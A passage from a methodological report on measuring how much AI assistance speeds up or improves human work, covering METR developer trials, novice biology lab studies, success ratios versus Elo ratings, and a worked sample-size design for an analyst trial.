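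The interval of 2% to 39% reflects only chance variation within this trial. The true effect would probably be different with other developers and other projects. If it varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, which would not be unusual in medicine, the 95% range for the next trial would run from 29% less time to about twice as much, even with the same AI. So the trial is good evidence that these tools slowed these developers, but weak evidence about programmers in general.

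The first trial's finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI is also out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

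METR nevertheless considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

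Withholding tasks can change the measured saving a lot. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, it saves 27.5% overall. But if the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 12.5%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

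TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for such differences in the data. The average saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. TFD arrived at a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data.

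TFD acknowledges that this figure is an illustration. METR reported how many developers withheld tasks but not how many tasks they withheld, so nobody knows whether half is right. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger gap. No adjustment based on the submitted tasks can show whether AI saves some people 90% of their time on tasks they never submit.

### A race between two attempts

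The 2025 result can be turned into a rating by imagining a race. Two equally skilled developers start the same task at the same moment, only one of them can use AI, and the first to finish wins. If the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve with standard deviation s, the unassisted developer wins with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.174}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root of 2 appears because both developers' times vary. The Elo formula then converts p into points.

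| Standard deviation of log time | Unassisted developer wins | Uplift in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | −34 |
| 0.62 | 57.9% | −55 |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | −68 |

With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of attempts take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical time. With 0.5, the range is 0.61 to 1.65. The value of 0.62 is the amount of noise that would produce the trial's interval of 2% to 39%, with 136 tasks in one condition and 110 in the other. Two attempts at the same task would probably vary less, because 0.62 includes differences in difficulty that the developers did not foresee. The loss could therefore be closer to 68 points, or more.

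For most purposes the time ratio is clearer. A manager scheduling 100 hours of work needs to know that it will take 119 hours with AI. Unlike the time ratio, the rating depends on how predictable the tasks are, for the same reason that a better move is worth fewer points in a game with more luck.

Recording only the winner of a race also discards the margin, so finishing a minute earlier counts as much as finishing a day earlier. If log times are normally distributed, an experimenter who records only winners needs about 57% more pairs of attempts to estimate a small effect as precisely as one who records the times.

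The rating is more useful when being first matters most, as when a company must fix a security hole before an attacker finds it.

A time saving means little if quality falls. In METR's first trial, other members of the project usually reviewed the code, and developers spent a further 15 minutes on corrections, on average, when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not. The review and corrections kept the quality of the code roughly equal. In the second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code or documentation differed with and without AI. A blind comparison of the finished work would show whether the faster work was worse.

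### Laboratory trials with novices

Average completion times are of little use when most people never finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks, which the researchers chose to represent skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. Assessors who did not know which participants had AI access checked each result against a fixed criterion.

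The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Only nine people did so, four with AI and five without. The table also shows cell culture, the core task with the highest success rates. The last column converts the results into Elo points with 95% margins, as if each person had played one game against the task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
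| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −44 ± 235 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 101 ± 115 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. The steps are not independent, because anyone who fails an early step is also missing from the later ones, but the pattern still suggests a modest benefit. The trial rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on these novices, but it does not show that there was no effect, since the main outcome is compatible with a gain of about 190 Elo points.

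In a smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. That difference corresponds to 311 Elo points, but with so few participants the margin is about ±490, too wide to show whether the AI helped. After a second attempt, a total of four participants with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but describes only two successes, one at the first attempt and one later. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

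Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room to see an improvement. In the larger trial, however, the hardest outcome produced only nine successes among 153 people, too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. The margin of error was half as wide for cell culture, which about half of the control group managed. A very hard task would reveal an AI that lets most novices succeed, but it can't measure a moderate gain. An item response model would let the experimenter combine tasks of several difficulties into one estimate, without having to guess the right difficulty beforehand.

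### Success ratios and rating differences

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the main measure of uplift in dangerous capabilities. In the notation used earlier for synergy,

$$U = \frac{P(H+A)}{P(H)}.$$

A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles performance. Dividing by the performance of the person or the AI, whichever is higher, gives a synergy ratio instead. The attraction of U is that anyone can understand it. But equal ratios can correspond to very different gains in rating points:

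| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 attempts | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1 | 122 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 | 170 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.0 | 45 | 417 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 | 417 |

In the second row, the odds of success rise from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.7. In the third, they rise from 9:11 to 9:1, a factor of 11. The odds also rise by a factor of 11 in the last row, though the ratio of success rates is only 1.1. Failures in that row fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The ratio therefore depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures, while the size of the rating difference is the same either way.

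Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect a ratio of at least 5, which no AI could reach on a task where more than 20% of people already succeed without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the AI has created a new capability. That is sensible if many people tried and failed, but one success among 77 people with AI and none among 76 without would also give an infinite ratio, and this could easily be luck. The rating difference becomes infinite as well. In such cases it is better to report the counts and the largest and smallest effects compatible with them.

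A paper may also describe an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of accuracies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based questions as novices without them, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper gives the interval for 4.16 as a range of odds ratios, 2.63 to 6.87, so 4.16 is presumably an odds ratio too. If so, it equals 248 Elo points, with a range from 168 to 335.

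When participants differ in ability, converting the group's success rates into ratings understates how much each person gained from AI, and wider differences make the error larger. Suppose half the participants have a 10% chance of success without AI, the other half have a 90% chance, and AI adds 174 Elo points for everyone. Their chances rise to 23% and 96%, so the group's success rate rises from 50% to 60%, which converts to a gain of only 68 points. Estimating each person's ability avoids this error but requires several tasks per person.

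The right scale for measuring uplift depends on the decision. Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people attempt something dangerous, doubling the success rate from 1% to 2% adds 10 successes, while doubling it from 20% to 40% adds 200. The ratio of success rates is still a useful early warning when success is rare, because a tenfold increase from a tiny base may be the first sign of a larger problem.

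A rating difference is most useful for predicting results on tasks of a different difficulty. If AI adds 170 points, someone with a 60% chance of success alone should have an 80% chance with AI. A finding that AI doubles the success rate could not be applied here, because doubling 60% gives 120%. The rating prediction holds only if AI adds about the same number of points at both difficulties, which an experimenter can check by including easy and hard tasks.

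### Contamination, training and secrecy

All of these measures compare people who have AI with people who don't, and it is getting harder to keep the second group from using it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One pointed out that patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas a control group with internet access can easily cheat. It is also unclear what counts as using AI. METR's first trial let developers without AI use search engines, which sometimes rely on AI.

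In Becker and colleagues' screen recordings, developers used AI in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden and prompted no AI model in about 16% of those where it was allowed. AI use therefore differed between the two conditions by about 78 percentage points instead of 100. If access affected completion time only through use, using AI made tasks take roughly 25% longer, compared with 19% for having access to it.

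Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the participants' laptops and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using it occasionally as a study aid, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favour an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. The main analysis should probably still include these participants, because people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them from only one group would make that group look better.

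Training in AI use changes what a trial measures. One interviewee expected little benefit for someone who had never used generative AI and possibly much more after six months of learning. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours with the code editor Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one person is too few to draw a conclusion from. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning the groups, so both groups had the same preparation. Their result is the uplift for novices with that much training, and a report on any such trial should include the amount of training in the estimand.

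The AI can also change during a trial. While planning a study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name was the same. If both groups work over the same weeks, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Researchers who want to measure one version of a model need its developer to keep that version available until the trial ends.

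Secrecy makes published figures hard to interpret. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, three will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that AI companies' reports often omit even whether participants had a day or a week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks companies to describe the people who provided the human baseline and explain how they recruited them and measured their performance. Companies would give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the public report.

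The standard mainly covers automated tests of an AI by itself and has only preliminary guidance on human trials, but the same arrangement would suit those trials too. A company could publish a rating difference without revealing the tasks, though the number would mean little unless someone outside the company had seen what the participants did.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People usually change which tasks they do when they get a faster tool. In a May note, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value compares the value of their work before and after AI, allowing for the change in tasks.

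Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the first two as

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}.$$

Here t is the time that one task of type j takes, x is the number of such tasks, and the superscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after AI.

METR's example is a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code. Each document or piece of code takes an hour. AI then halves the time for code but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still divides the day equally, daily output rises from four pieces of code to eight, and stays at four documents. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code.

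| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| Value | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| New tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

The gaps between the three figures widen as AI improves. If code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. Two trials of the same AI could therefore measure very different speed-ups if one used a list of tasks from 2021 and the other used the tasks people are doing now.

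Value always lies between the other two if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. But people choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and they can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial thought that AI saved them time when it slowed them down. If they had moved towards tasks where they could use it, their output might have become less valuable. METR acknowledges that such mistakes can reverse the order.

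Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each would have taken months without AI, so AI saved an enormous amount of time. But the gain in value was modest, because the author had never considered such apps worth making.

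METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, asking them to estimate separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. Separate estimates avoid confusing speed with value, but they rely on the same kind of self-assessment that was wrong in 2025 even about the direction of the effect.

Another approach is to infer uplift from records of what people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI did not speed up anything else, total output would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as high. Kwa shows that this estimate changes little whether code and other work are substitutes or complements.

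The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is still worth the same. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they had AI. If the figure for Anthropic were 1.83, in the middle of this range, its code output would have risen by a factor of 4.4 instead of eight, and the same model would give an uplift of 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which allows for AI probably helping more with less important code.

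A rating could get closer to value than any of these. An experimenter could assign AI or no AI to people for a whole day, let them decide what to work on instead of giving them a fixed list of tasks, and ask their employer to choose blindly between two people's output. The choice would reflect which day's work was worth more, subject to the usual biases of judges. The result would be in rating points, though, which an employer can't compare directly with the price of a subscription.

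### Comparing people who use successive models

If too few people will work without AI, experimenters can still compare an older model with a newer one. The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving engineers about 50 economically important tasks and measuring how long they take with each new model. Different engineers would do the same task with different models, because anyone repeating a task would be faster. The post estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per model if each task took about an hour, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists in a field such as cybersecurity.

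METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a note on a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This is effectively a break-even handicap, since the people with the newer model could give up 3.6 hours and still do equally well. The result comes from a single task, so it may reflect that task as much as the models. But the design solves several problems of the developer trials. Everyone gets an AI, so people have less reason to refuse. The experimenter chooses the task, so nobody can withhold it. Only active human time counts, which excludes time people spend on something else while an agent works.

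The comparison can't measure the total uplift from AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast on that task. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. The same problem arises in a chess tournament where every player has help.

Researchers could chain successive comparisons back to an old trial that had an unassisted group, but errors would accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 15%, a chain of four has one of about 30%. Including the same old model in every round would limit this, because each new model would be compared with it directly. An open-weight model would be particularly suitable because researchers can store and run it themselves, so no company can withdraw or update it.

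The choice of tasks also favours newer models. According to the post, AI companies train each model to do what engineers are paid for now, so a list of such tasks will include many on which the next model improves most. By the time people use that model, they may have moved on to other work. The chain would then overstate progress at every step, and the error would grow with each added step. Adding a few new tasks in each round, and testing the old model on them too, would show how much of the gain depends on the choice of tasks.

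### The designs compared

The table covers trials already run and the proposed alternatives. The first figure for participant time is an estimate from the hours worked in METR's 2025 trial, and the second is the maximum time that participants in the biology trial could have spent in the laboratory.

| Design | Estimand | Main bias | Cost | What a rating would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task assigned to AI or no AI | Change in time on the tasks people submit | People withhold tasks they want AI for | About $74,000 in pay | Little for speed; blind comparison could check quality |
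| Each person assigned to AI or no AI on fixed tasks | Change in the chance of success | Too few successes; AI use in the control group | Up to 24,000 participant-hours | One scale for tasks of different difficulty |
| Each person assigned to AI or no AI for all their work | Change in the value of a day's work | People who rely on AI refuse to join | High, because people differ so much | A measure of value without a fixed list of tasks |
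| Older model against newer model on the same tasks | Gain from the newer model | Tasks that suit the newer model | About $10,000 per model for routine software tasks | Links between many models through a common anchor |
| Survey of users | Perceived change in speed or value | People misjudge how much AI helps | Low | Very little |
| Records of output before and after AI | Change in the amount produced | Longer or less useful work; other changes over time | Low if the records exist | Blind comparison of samples could adjust for quality |

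## Sample size and a worked design for a rating-based trial

The design below illustrates how many people and how much work a trial with both a rating scale and a calibrated handicap would need. No one has run this trial, and its inputs are assumed round numbers that a pilot study would have to replace.

### The task and the estimand

The participants are professional data analysts who write one-page reports in response to briefs. Each brief contains a small dataset and a question, such as whether a price rise drove customers away. A judge can compare two reports in about five minutes. Analysts can use extra time to check their figures or improve their argument, so a time handicap makes sense.

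The estimand is the average effect of access to one named version of an AI model on the log-odds that judges prefer a participant's report to a fixed report on the same brief. It applies to professional analysts with four hours of practice, working under a 30-minute limit during their first four days of use.

### Running the trial

1. The experimenter recruits 20 analysts and gives each of them four hours of practice with the AI.
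2. Analysts outside the trial write one report on each of 40 briefs, in 30 minutes and without AI. These reports are the anchors.
3. Every participant writes one report on each brief, 20 with AI and 20 without. The experimenter splits the briefs into two sets at random. Half the participants have AI for one set and half for the other, so every brief produces ten assisted and ten unassisted reports.
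4. The work takes four days, with ten reports a day. Half the participants have AI on days 1 and 4, and the other half on days 2 and 3. If people improve by the same amount each day, practice cancels out within each person.
5. In each condition, a participant has 15 minutes for five reports, 30 minutes for ten and 60 minutes for five, assigned at random.
6. Three judges compare each report with the anchor for its brief, and the majority decides. They don't know who had AI. They will come to recognise the anchors, but this doesn't reveal which of the other reports involved AI.

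Nobody sees the same brief twice, so participants can't reuse what the AI told them about it. They may still change how they work as they get used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi describe this source of bias in trials that switch assistance on and off. Having participants work whole days with or without AI reduces the switching but doesn't remove the bias. The experimenter should therefore compare each person's first and second days with AI, and not present the result as the effect of months of use.

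### The analysis

The experimenter publishes the model before the trial starts. If participant i writes a report on brief j, the log-odds that it beats the anchor are

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \beta_j + (\tau + u_i + v_j)\,a_{ij} + \kappa_{a_{ij}}\log_2\!\left(\frac{m_{ij}}{30}\right).$$

As before, θ is ability without AI, τ is the uplift (here an average), and a is 1 with AI and 0 without. β is the strength of the anchor. The terms u and v let the uplift differ between people and between briefs. The time limit is m minutes, and κ is the value of doubling it, which the model estimates separately with AI (κ₁) and without (κ₀).

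This is a hierarchical model, meaning it treats the participants' uplifts as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It therefore pulls each person's estimate toward the average. If the average uplift is 100 Elo points and one participant's own reports suggest 200, the model would estimate that person's uplift at about 147 under the assumptions below, because roughly half of such a difference is luck.

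The time limits also give a break-even handicap, the limit at which an assisted analyst does as well as an unassisted one with 30 minutes:

$$m^{*} = 30 \times 2^{-\tau/\kappa_1}.$$

If the uplift is 100 points and each doubling of time adds 156 points, one of the estimates from online chess, the answer is 19 minutes. The 95% range in this trial would run from about 13 to 28 minutes, so the rating difference should be the main outcome.

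### How many people and how many reports

Even if the experimenter does everything right, the estimate varies for three reasons. A comparison can go either way by luck, AI helps some people more than others, and it suits some briefs better than others. Leaving out the briefs for now, the standard error of the average uplift is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{8}{n}\right)},$$

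where N is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons per person in each condition, and σ is the standard deviation of people's true uplifts. The 8 comes from the single-contest formula, which gives a variance of 4/n in each condition when contests are even.

Suppose σ is 0.6 logits, or 104 Elo points. With 20 people and 20 comparisons per condition, the bracket is 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.195 logits, or 34 Elo points. Raising the comparisons to 100 per condition reduces the standard error to 26 points, for five times the work. Doubling the number of people instead reduces it to 24 points, for twice the work. Even an unlimited number of reports from the same 20 people would leave a standard error of 23 points.

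*Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of the same form to show how experimenters can trade people for repetitions. In one reaction-time experiment, a study could have had high power with either 8 people and more than 50 trials each, or more than 20 people and fewer than 10 trials each. In all eight datasets the paper examines, luck (the variation within a person's results) was larger than the variation between people. In the analyst trial, luck contributes more than the differences between people until each person has about 22 comparisons per condition. After that, further reports from the same people add much less power.

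For a fixed number of reports, the average uplift is always estimated more precisely when more people write fewer reports each. Recruitment and training limit how far this can go. If everyone needs four hours of practice, the design that takes the least participant time has each person write about nine reports per condition, but it saves only about 12% of the time needed for 20. Using 20 also gives a better estimate of how much people differ. It still isn't enough to measure an individual, since one person's estimated uplift has a standard error of about 110 points.

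The assumed spread in uplift may be too small. Riedl and Weidmann's estimates of the standard deviations and correlation in the chatbot experiment imply a spread of about 200 Elo points, almost twice the assumed value. That would raise the standard error from 34 to 52. Professional analysts are probably more alike than the people in that experiment, but selecting very similar participants makes the results less applicable to other people.

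### Adding the differences between tasks

The formula so far treats the 40 briefs as if they were the only ones that mattered. To generalise to other briefs, the experimenter has to allow for the possibility that these 40 happened to suit the AI unusually well or badly. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give standard errors for designs in which both people and tasks are samples. In the notation used here, their result for this kind of crossover becomes

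$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\omega^2}{J} + \frac{8}{nN}},$$

where J is the number of briefs and ω is the standard deviation of the uplift between them. The difficulty of a brief drops out because each one appears equally often with and without AI. The table assumes that ω is also 0.6 logits.

| People | Reports per person in each condition | Briefs | Standard error without task variance | Standard error with task variance |
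|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 26 | 27 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 24 | 29 |
| 40 | 20 | 200 | 24 | 25 |
| 80 | 5 | 40 | 27 | 32 |

The second row is more precise than the third because 100 reports per condition require 200 briefs, and using more briefs reduces the effect of task variance. The fourth row gets most of that benefit without the extra writing. Its 40 people are split into five groups of eight, and each group has its own 40 briefs. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each response takes a lot of effort. Giving every person different briefs would be more precise still, but a trial with 20 people would then need 800 of them.

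Too few tasks can ruin a trial, however many people take part. With eight briefs, the standard error could never fall below 37 points, even with thousands of participants. Judd and colleagues mention a field of psychology where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets, their word for the things participants respond to. If researchers analyse such data as though the targets didn't vary, they will find too many effects that disappear with other targets.

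### The chance of detecting an effect

A trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level if the true uplift is about 2.8 standard errors. The basic design has a standard error of 38 points, so it could detect an uplift of 106 points with that probability. The uplift in this report's running example is 100 points, so 20 people are slightly too few, and 23 would be enough.

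*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, the basic design could detect only uplifts of 138 points or more. Detecting an uplift of 100 points would take 48 people with the original 40 briefs, or 33 with 200 briefs. If people's uplifts varied by 200 points, as in the chatbot data, it would take about 110 people with 40 briefs. These figures are slightly too low because the calculations treat the variances as known.

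### Matching people with opponents

The calculations assume even contests, but a strong analyst might beat nearly every anchor. If abilities vary by 200 Elo points around the anchors' level, the luck term grows by almost half and the standard error rises from 34 to 38, before adding task variance. Matching each analyst with anchors of equal ability would reduce the number of comparisons needed by about a third.

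The safest way to get most of this benefit is to write a weaker, a middling and a stronger anchor for every brief, and use the practice reports to choose which level each participant faces, both with and without AI. The analysis leaves out the practice reports, so a lucky practice session can make the matching worse without biasing the uplift estimate.

Adaptive methods go further and use the results so far to choose each comparison. They are popular for judging essays, but they can exaggerate differences. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalysed comparisons of 150 English essays from school examinations. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the adaptive comparisons alone gave the essays a standard deviation of 4.60 logits, or about 800 Elo points. Adding comparisons with random and all-play-all pairings reduced this to 1.52 logits, or 264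 points.

Hamilton and Tawn attribute the error to how the method pairs essays. When it pairs two that both seem strong, one has to win, and the winner then looks exceptional because it beat a strong essay. Many more comparisons would correct this, but each essay had only about 14 in the adaptive study. If the gap between assisted and unassisted reports stretched as much as the essay ratings did, an uplift of 100 points would look like 300.

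The usual reliability check can also fail. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* shows by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability above 0.8 even when the judgements are random.

Hamilton and Tawn tested a correction that treats every item as having won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item. It reduced the spread to between 1.43 and 1.91 logits, depending on its strength, but the stronger version shrank the ratings too much when pairings were random. They also propose simulating the adaptive procedure many times to measure the bias and subtract it. They couldn't do this for the essay data because the details of the pairing algorithm weren't available, so anyone who uses adaptive pairing should publish the pairing code.

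### Adjusting the handicap as the trial goes on

Psychologists often use a staircase procedure to measure perceptual thresholds, such as the faintest light a person can see. The task gets harder after each correct answer and easier after each mistake. With equal steps, the difficulty settles around the level where the person succeeds half the time. In the analyst trial, an assisted participant would lose some minutes after each win and regain them after each loss, so the time limit would hover around the break-even handicap.

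How many assisted reports a staircase saves depends on the uplift. If the uplift is 100 points, the fixed limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes already provide 86% of the information that perfectly even contests would, so a staircase could save at most 14% of the reports. If the uplift is 400 points, the fixed limits provide only 36%, and a staircase could save almost two-thirds. A small pilot would show which case is closer, and the experimenter could then choose better fixed limits.

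A staircase would also be hard to run here, because judges would have to reach a verdict on each report before the participant could start the next. Staircases are better suited to programming problems that a computer can test immediately.

The number of repetitions is another difficulty. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) compared three ways of choosing what to show people in vision tests. It used 180 to 184 trials with fixed levels, up to 150 with staircases, and 64 with QUEST+, which calculates the most informative level after each answer. All these trials fitted into about an hour, whereas 64 reports would take an analyst 36 hours.

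Staircases can also distort the results if we average each analyst's win rate at a given time limit. Suppose 100 equally good analysts each write two reports with AI, and each has a 60% chance of beating the anchor in 30 minutes. Those who win the first time get 20 minutes for the second report, and those who lose get 30 minutes again. On average, 60 analysts win the first time, so their win rate at 30 minutes is 100%. Of the other 40, 24 win the second time and have a win rate of 50%, while 16 lose twice and have a win rate of 0%. The average of these win rates is 72%, although everyone's true chance is 60%. Pooling all 140 reports written in 30 minutes gives 84 wins, which is 60%.

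Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022) find in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* that adaptive designs cause this kind of bias in small samples, mainly in the slope of the curve relating success to difficulty. They also point out that analysing separate estimates for each person is less efficient than fitting one model to all the data. That model has to allow for differences in ability, because the better analysts will have written more of the reports with short limits.

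In the analyst trial, the slope is the number of rating points that a doubling of time is worth. A staircase could therefore give the right break-even time but convert it into too many points. If the break-even time is 19 minutes and a doubling appears to be worth 200 points instead of 156, the uplift will appear to be 128 points instead of 100. An experimenter who wants Elo points should keep the fixed limits, or at least assign them in a randomly chosen part of the trial.

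### Lessons from testing chess engines

Stockfish's programmers test changes by playing the new version against the old one. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the programmers analyse the games in pairs with five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins, which saves a substantial amount of computing. If an opening favours White by 200 Elo points, two equal engines will usually win one game each, and an analyst who treats the games as unrelated coin tosses will overstate the margin of error in the score by about 17%.

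In the analyst trial, the briefs correspond to the openings. Some anchors are harder to beat than others, but every brief appears in both conditions, so the model can separate an anchor's strength from the effect of AI.

The forum discussion *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2018) includes the usual rule that comparing two engine versions through a third opponent takes four times as many games as comparing them directly, unless shared openings make the results correlated. The anchor adds less work in the analyst trial, because the same anchor report is used in 20 comparisons and participants write only one new report for each. For the same amount of writing, direct comparisons between assisted and unassisted reports would halve the luck term, reducing the standard error from 34 to 29. It would be sensible to have judges make some direct comparisons too, and to keep the anchors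 as a link to later trials.

Stockfish's tests also stop as soon as the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses chosen in advance. An AI trial could save money by stopping early too, but this is more useful for deciding whether AI helps than for measuring how much. Kristensen and colleagues warn that if a trial stops because the effect looks very large, the simple estimate will be too high.

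### What recording only wins costs

The basic design takes 450 hours of writing, 80 hours of practice, 20 hours to write the anchors and 200 hours of judging. At $50 an hour for everyone, it costs $37,500. A trial with the same writing and practice hours that recorded only how long people took to finish would need no judges or anchors and would cost $26,500, but it would not measure the quality of the reports.

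The judges could instead score each report. Reading one report at a time would take perhaps half as long, which brings the total to $31,500. As with the race times, if quality follows a normal curve, recording only wins requires 57% more comparisons than recording accurate scores when the two sides are evenly matched. It requires 89% more when one side wins 76% of the time, and about three times as many at odds of 10 to 1.

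The effect on the whole trial is smaller because using scores instead of wins doesn't reduce the differences between people or tasks. In the basic design, the standard error would be about 35 points with perfect scores, versus 38 with wins. The loss matters more when luck causes most of the error, as in a trial with only a few reports per person. Judges can recover most of it by also saying whether the better report is slightly or much better. If the categories are well chosen and judges use them consistently, the 57% penalty could fall to about 13%.

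Exact times are usually worth recording, since clocks are accurate and cheap. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared the mental workload of 20 software engineering students with and without AI as they worked on six code-reading tasks. Its analysis of the logarithm of reaction times had an 80% chance of detecting a 5.9% change. Recording only which of two reactions was faster could have raised the detectable change to about 7.5%. These were reaction times during the tasks, and a trial of how long whole tasks take would be much less precise. Recording wins instead has an advantage if a few times are extreme, because a day lost to broken software counts as one defeat but could dominate an average.

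Scores from judges are a weaker case, because the size of a win is useful only if judges can measure it. The evidence here comes from AI judges. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared two models that judged pieces of advice. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared each piece with a reference, and at 0.36 when they scored each piece separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1.6 judgements per piece with comparisons and about seven with separate scores. In that case, comparisons would be the better choice even though they discard the margin. However, the models agreed more when they separately scored general quality, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.78, so the advantage of comparing depends on what the judges assess.

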